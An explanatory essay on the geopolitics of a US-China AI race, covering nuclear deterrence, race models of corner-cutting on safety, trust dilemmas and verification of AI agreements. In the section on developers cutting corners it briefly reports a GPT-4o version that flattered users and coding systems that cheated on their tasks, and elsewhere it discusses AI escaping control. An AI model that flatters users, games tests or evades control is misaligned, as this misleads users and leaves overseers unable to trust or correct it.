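Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power to stop research that appears harmless, especially when many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The United States and China could already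 fight over the island, and an AI race would give each another reason not to back down.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

A follower has most to fear if the leader could use AI to disarm it. Political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to the same collection as Mueller, thinks this is very unlikely. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its opponent's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

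According to Fearon, a country launching a first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test them together beforehand. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or by moving its weapons at random, since even a superintelligent computer could not predict random movements. A perfect defense would be harder still, because some missiles can change course unpredictably. A country that could not get its missiles through could also try to smuggle bombs in, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

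Economic growth would not solve the leader's problem either. North Korea has a tiny economy and a small arsenal, but invading it would be extremely dangerous for the United States. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, China could still destroy American cities.

Fearon's argument matters for the preventive-war model, in which peace depends on whether the declining side trusts that the damage a war would do will still restrain its rival later. If China expects to keep a second-strike capability, it can tolerate falling behind in AI, as Gorbachev could tolerate the Soviet Union falling behind in wealth.

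One weakness is that the weaker country may not have time to respond. It needs years to build submarines and decoys, and the Soviet Union took most of a decade after the Cuban crisis to build a force that could survive a first strike. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI and wrote another of the papers, thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. But the leader would also need time to build the sensors and weapons that its better software would need to sink a submarine, and the other side might notice.

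Rendall and colleagues object that people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon reasonably answers that if we allow AI any ability not ruled out by physics, we can imagine endless dangers with no defense against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all research on such AI everywhere at once, by force if necessary, and racing to build it first would make little sense. His case is strong for AI somewhat better than people at research and planning, but harder to judge for AI far beyond them.

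He also accepts that AI could help a country take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore make a country bolder in limited conflicts that might grow into nuclear war, even if that country could never win a nuclear war.

### What leaders believe

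Even if Fearon is right, a Chinese or American president may not agree with him. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do now and will do soon. In 1983, for example, Soviet planners were more afraid because they mistakenly believed that the Pershing II could reach Moscow.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AI would have a similar effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imagined AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response. The participants were in a seminar and had nothing to lose, so the exercises are better evidence of how they reasoned than of what a president would do.

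Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that if AI will be powerful, it seems right to tell governments so, but governments that believe it are more likely to consider attacking each other. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though he concedes that the US government has little influence over this. In the 1950s, one leader's boasts about missiles were enough to speed up his opponent's weapons programs. Today anyone raising money for a data center can make similar boasts about AI, and AI companies have a strong incentive to do so because they need investors.

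Sarah Kreps, whose paper opens the debate in the collection, also thinks misjudgment is the main danger. She believes the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She therefore favors getting through this period quickly, with enough openness that each side can follow the other's progress. AGI itself might then help prevent wars by showing leaders how an opponent was likely to interpret a threat or a blockade.

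Kreps blames uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This is only partly right about Cuba, because by 1962 both governments knew that the United States had far more nuclear weapons, and this gave Khrushchev a reason to send his missiles. The early 1970s support her explanation, since the two sides broadly agreed about the balance then and relations were better.

The larger problem is that Kreps wants both speed and openness, and countries in a hurry usually become more secretive because any information they share might help a rival. If each government trusted only its own AGI, there could also be two sets of forecasts instead of one. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage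 is closer to the truth, the murky period will be short whether or not anyone tries to shorten it, leaving little time to arrange openness.

### How knowing the score can make a race less safe

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models another drawback of openness. In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

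A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and everyone knows that one of them is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just overtake it by choosing s − d. The follower would then have a chance s − d of a safe victory. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), so it will be content to lose only if

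s(1 − e) ≥ s − d,

which is the same as

s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore trade its lead for a safety level of at most d/e. Above that level, the follower will cut corners and win.

Now suppose that e is 1 and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the best choice for both is a safety level of 0.5. The table compares this with what happens when both teams know both capabilities.

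| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0.5 | 50% |
| The leader is ahead by 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The leader is ahead by 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The leader is ahead by 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The score, averaged over all possible leads | 0.33 | 67% |

On average, knowing the size of the lead raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent. A team that doesn't know its position takes some precautions, because it might already be far ahead, and cutting corners would then add risk for no benefit. If it knows its lead is narrow, it has to drop those precautions to stay ahead. Knowing the lead makes the race safer only when the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

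This is the clearest argument that a wide lead is less likely to cause accidents than a close race. It also conflicts with Kreps's advice. Seeing each other's progress clearly might make the United States and China less likely to go to war by mistake, but it would give them more reason to neglect safety if they found they were nearly level.

The model's numbers should not be taken as estimates. It assumes safety only slows a team down, although customers and armies want AI that follows instructions. It also assumes teams know how much risk they are taking and care equally about disasters.

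Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe look at races between countries instead of teams in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022). They recall the false alarms in American and Soviet warning systems, and describe the United States and China as being in an increasingly dangerous race, with both governments trying to gain a lead in access to advanced chips. Countries' policies can change the enmity between them as well as the size of the lead. In the 2016 model, suppose that a leader is ahead by 0.2 and the follower's enmity is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.3 but raise the follower's enmity to 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

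### Are developers already cutting corners?

Brundage argued in 2025 that competition was already making AI companies less careful. In 2023 they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and widely used coding systems cheated on the problems they were supposed to solve. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did.

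Brundage acknowledges that better procedures could explain some of the shorter testing times, but he replies that companies with better procedures would have fixed more of the known problems before release. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay part of its next model by at least six weeks is evidence in the other direction. But Anthropic was ahead of its commercial rivals at the time, so the theoretical model would predict some extra caution.

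Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", and it could then use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan requires the United States to win, China to refrain from attacking while it is losing, and the American government to want to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

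Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of racing into three: a rival may overtake you, the race may cause a war, or the AI may escape everyone's control. Most arguments for racing address only the first. They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare the situation to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. In the 2016 model, such officials would have an enmity close to 1.

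A wide lead reduces the danger from haste only if the leader uses it to slow down. If the leader keeps going at full speed, it frightens its rival without becoming any safer.

### When it pays to hold back

Whether two countries can slow down together depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. In this model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each sabotages the other. The possibility of new superweapons or a preemptive strike makes this worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems with the wrong goals.

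Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is so dangerous that the situation is a trust dilemma instead. Each country would rather hold back if it knew the other would do the same. The table shows invented payoffs for one country.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth 3 because the country might win but might also lose control of its AI. If the danger were small and racing alone were worth 5, racing would always be the better choice, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

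With the payoffs in the table, the decision depends on trust. Suppose the country thinks the other side will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 4q, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so it should hold back only if q is more than two thirds. Two governments that both want to slow down could therefore still race because neither trusts the other enough. They would need some way to check that the other is holding back, and to agree that AI is dangerous enough to make racing alone worse than both holding back.

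Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make sure it can survive whatever happens, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slow AI down. It would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, which it could do without Chinese agreement. The idea comes from the Cold War, when forces that could survive a first strike gave each side less reason to strike early. An American government that could ride out a Chinese breakthrough would be under less pressure to race or attack, and China would gain less from sabotage.

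Frelinger and Mueller want to protect data centers, which conflicts directly with the plan for deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need data centers to stay vulnerable so that each country can stop the other. During the Cold War, the superpowers could protect their missiles while leaving their cities exposed, which discouraged a first strike by either side. But a data center is both a target and something its owner might use to dominate others, so protecting it reassures the owner and alarms the rival. The Rideout strategy still seems safer, since it doesn't require anyone to judge correctly when to bomb a nuclear-armed country. However, it does little about the danger from haste, because a resilient AI industry can still build an AI that nobody controls.

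### Where the Cold War comparison fails

Governments owned the nuclear weapons of the Cold War and decided how many to build, whereas private companies are building the most advanced AI. Arms makers lobbied for more missiles and bombers but could not deploy them on their own. An AI company can release a model for purely commercial reasons and change the balance of power between two countries. Kreps worries that a company's misstep could cause a crisis that no government intended. Mueller adds that companies may refuse to pay for the protection their government wants, and that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control AGI built by an American company. That doubt could make them less afraid of the United States, but it would also make American promises less credible.

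A more basic difference is that AI might act for itself. A warhead has no aims, so the danger depended only on who had it and whether they would use it. A country could win the race to superintelligence and still lose control of what it had built. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more. The United States and China share an interest in preventing this, because either country's failure to control its AI would harm the other. The nearest Cold War parallel, though not a close one, is the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on controlling AI in the same way, since a country can publish it without a treaty.

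AI could also leave people less time to correct mistakes. In 1979 American officers had about six minutes to find out that a Soviet attack on their screens was a simulation. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated forces on both sides respond to each other before anyone understands what has happened, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful as a statement of intent, but neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping to it, and it does not cover conventional weapons, with which a flash war would probably begin.

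Weak verification is a problem for almost any agreement about AI. The arms-control agreements of 1972 worked partly because satellites could count missile silos. In their paper for the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspections would not help as much with AI. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's armed forces, but one checking what an AI model was for might have to see its code, its training data and how people were using it in both the economy and the military. Few governments would allow this. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading countries and companies form a kind of cartel and agree to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware.

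Brundage is more hopeful because advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips much as they once counted missiles. But a Chinese company can rent chips in another country, the same chips can run a hospital's records or a drone fleet, and a better training method gets more out of each chip. Counting chips could reveal a very large secret project, but not how close it was to success.

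The American and Soviet economies were largely separate, while the American and Chinese AI industries depend on many of the same suppliers. American companies design most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company, ASML, supplies essential manufacturing machines. A war over Taiwan would therefore damage both countries' AI programs. The United States also uses this dependence to put pressure on China through export controls. But Brundage warns that if the two countries develop separate supply chains, they will have less reason to negotiate and computing power will be harder to track.
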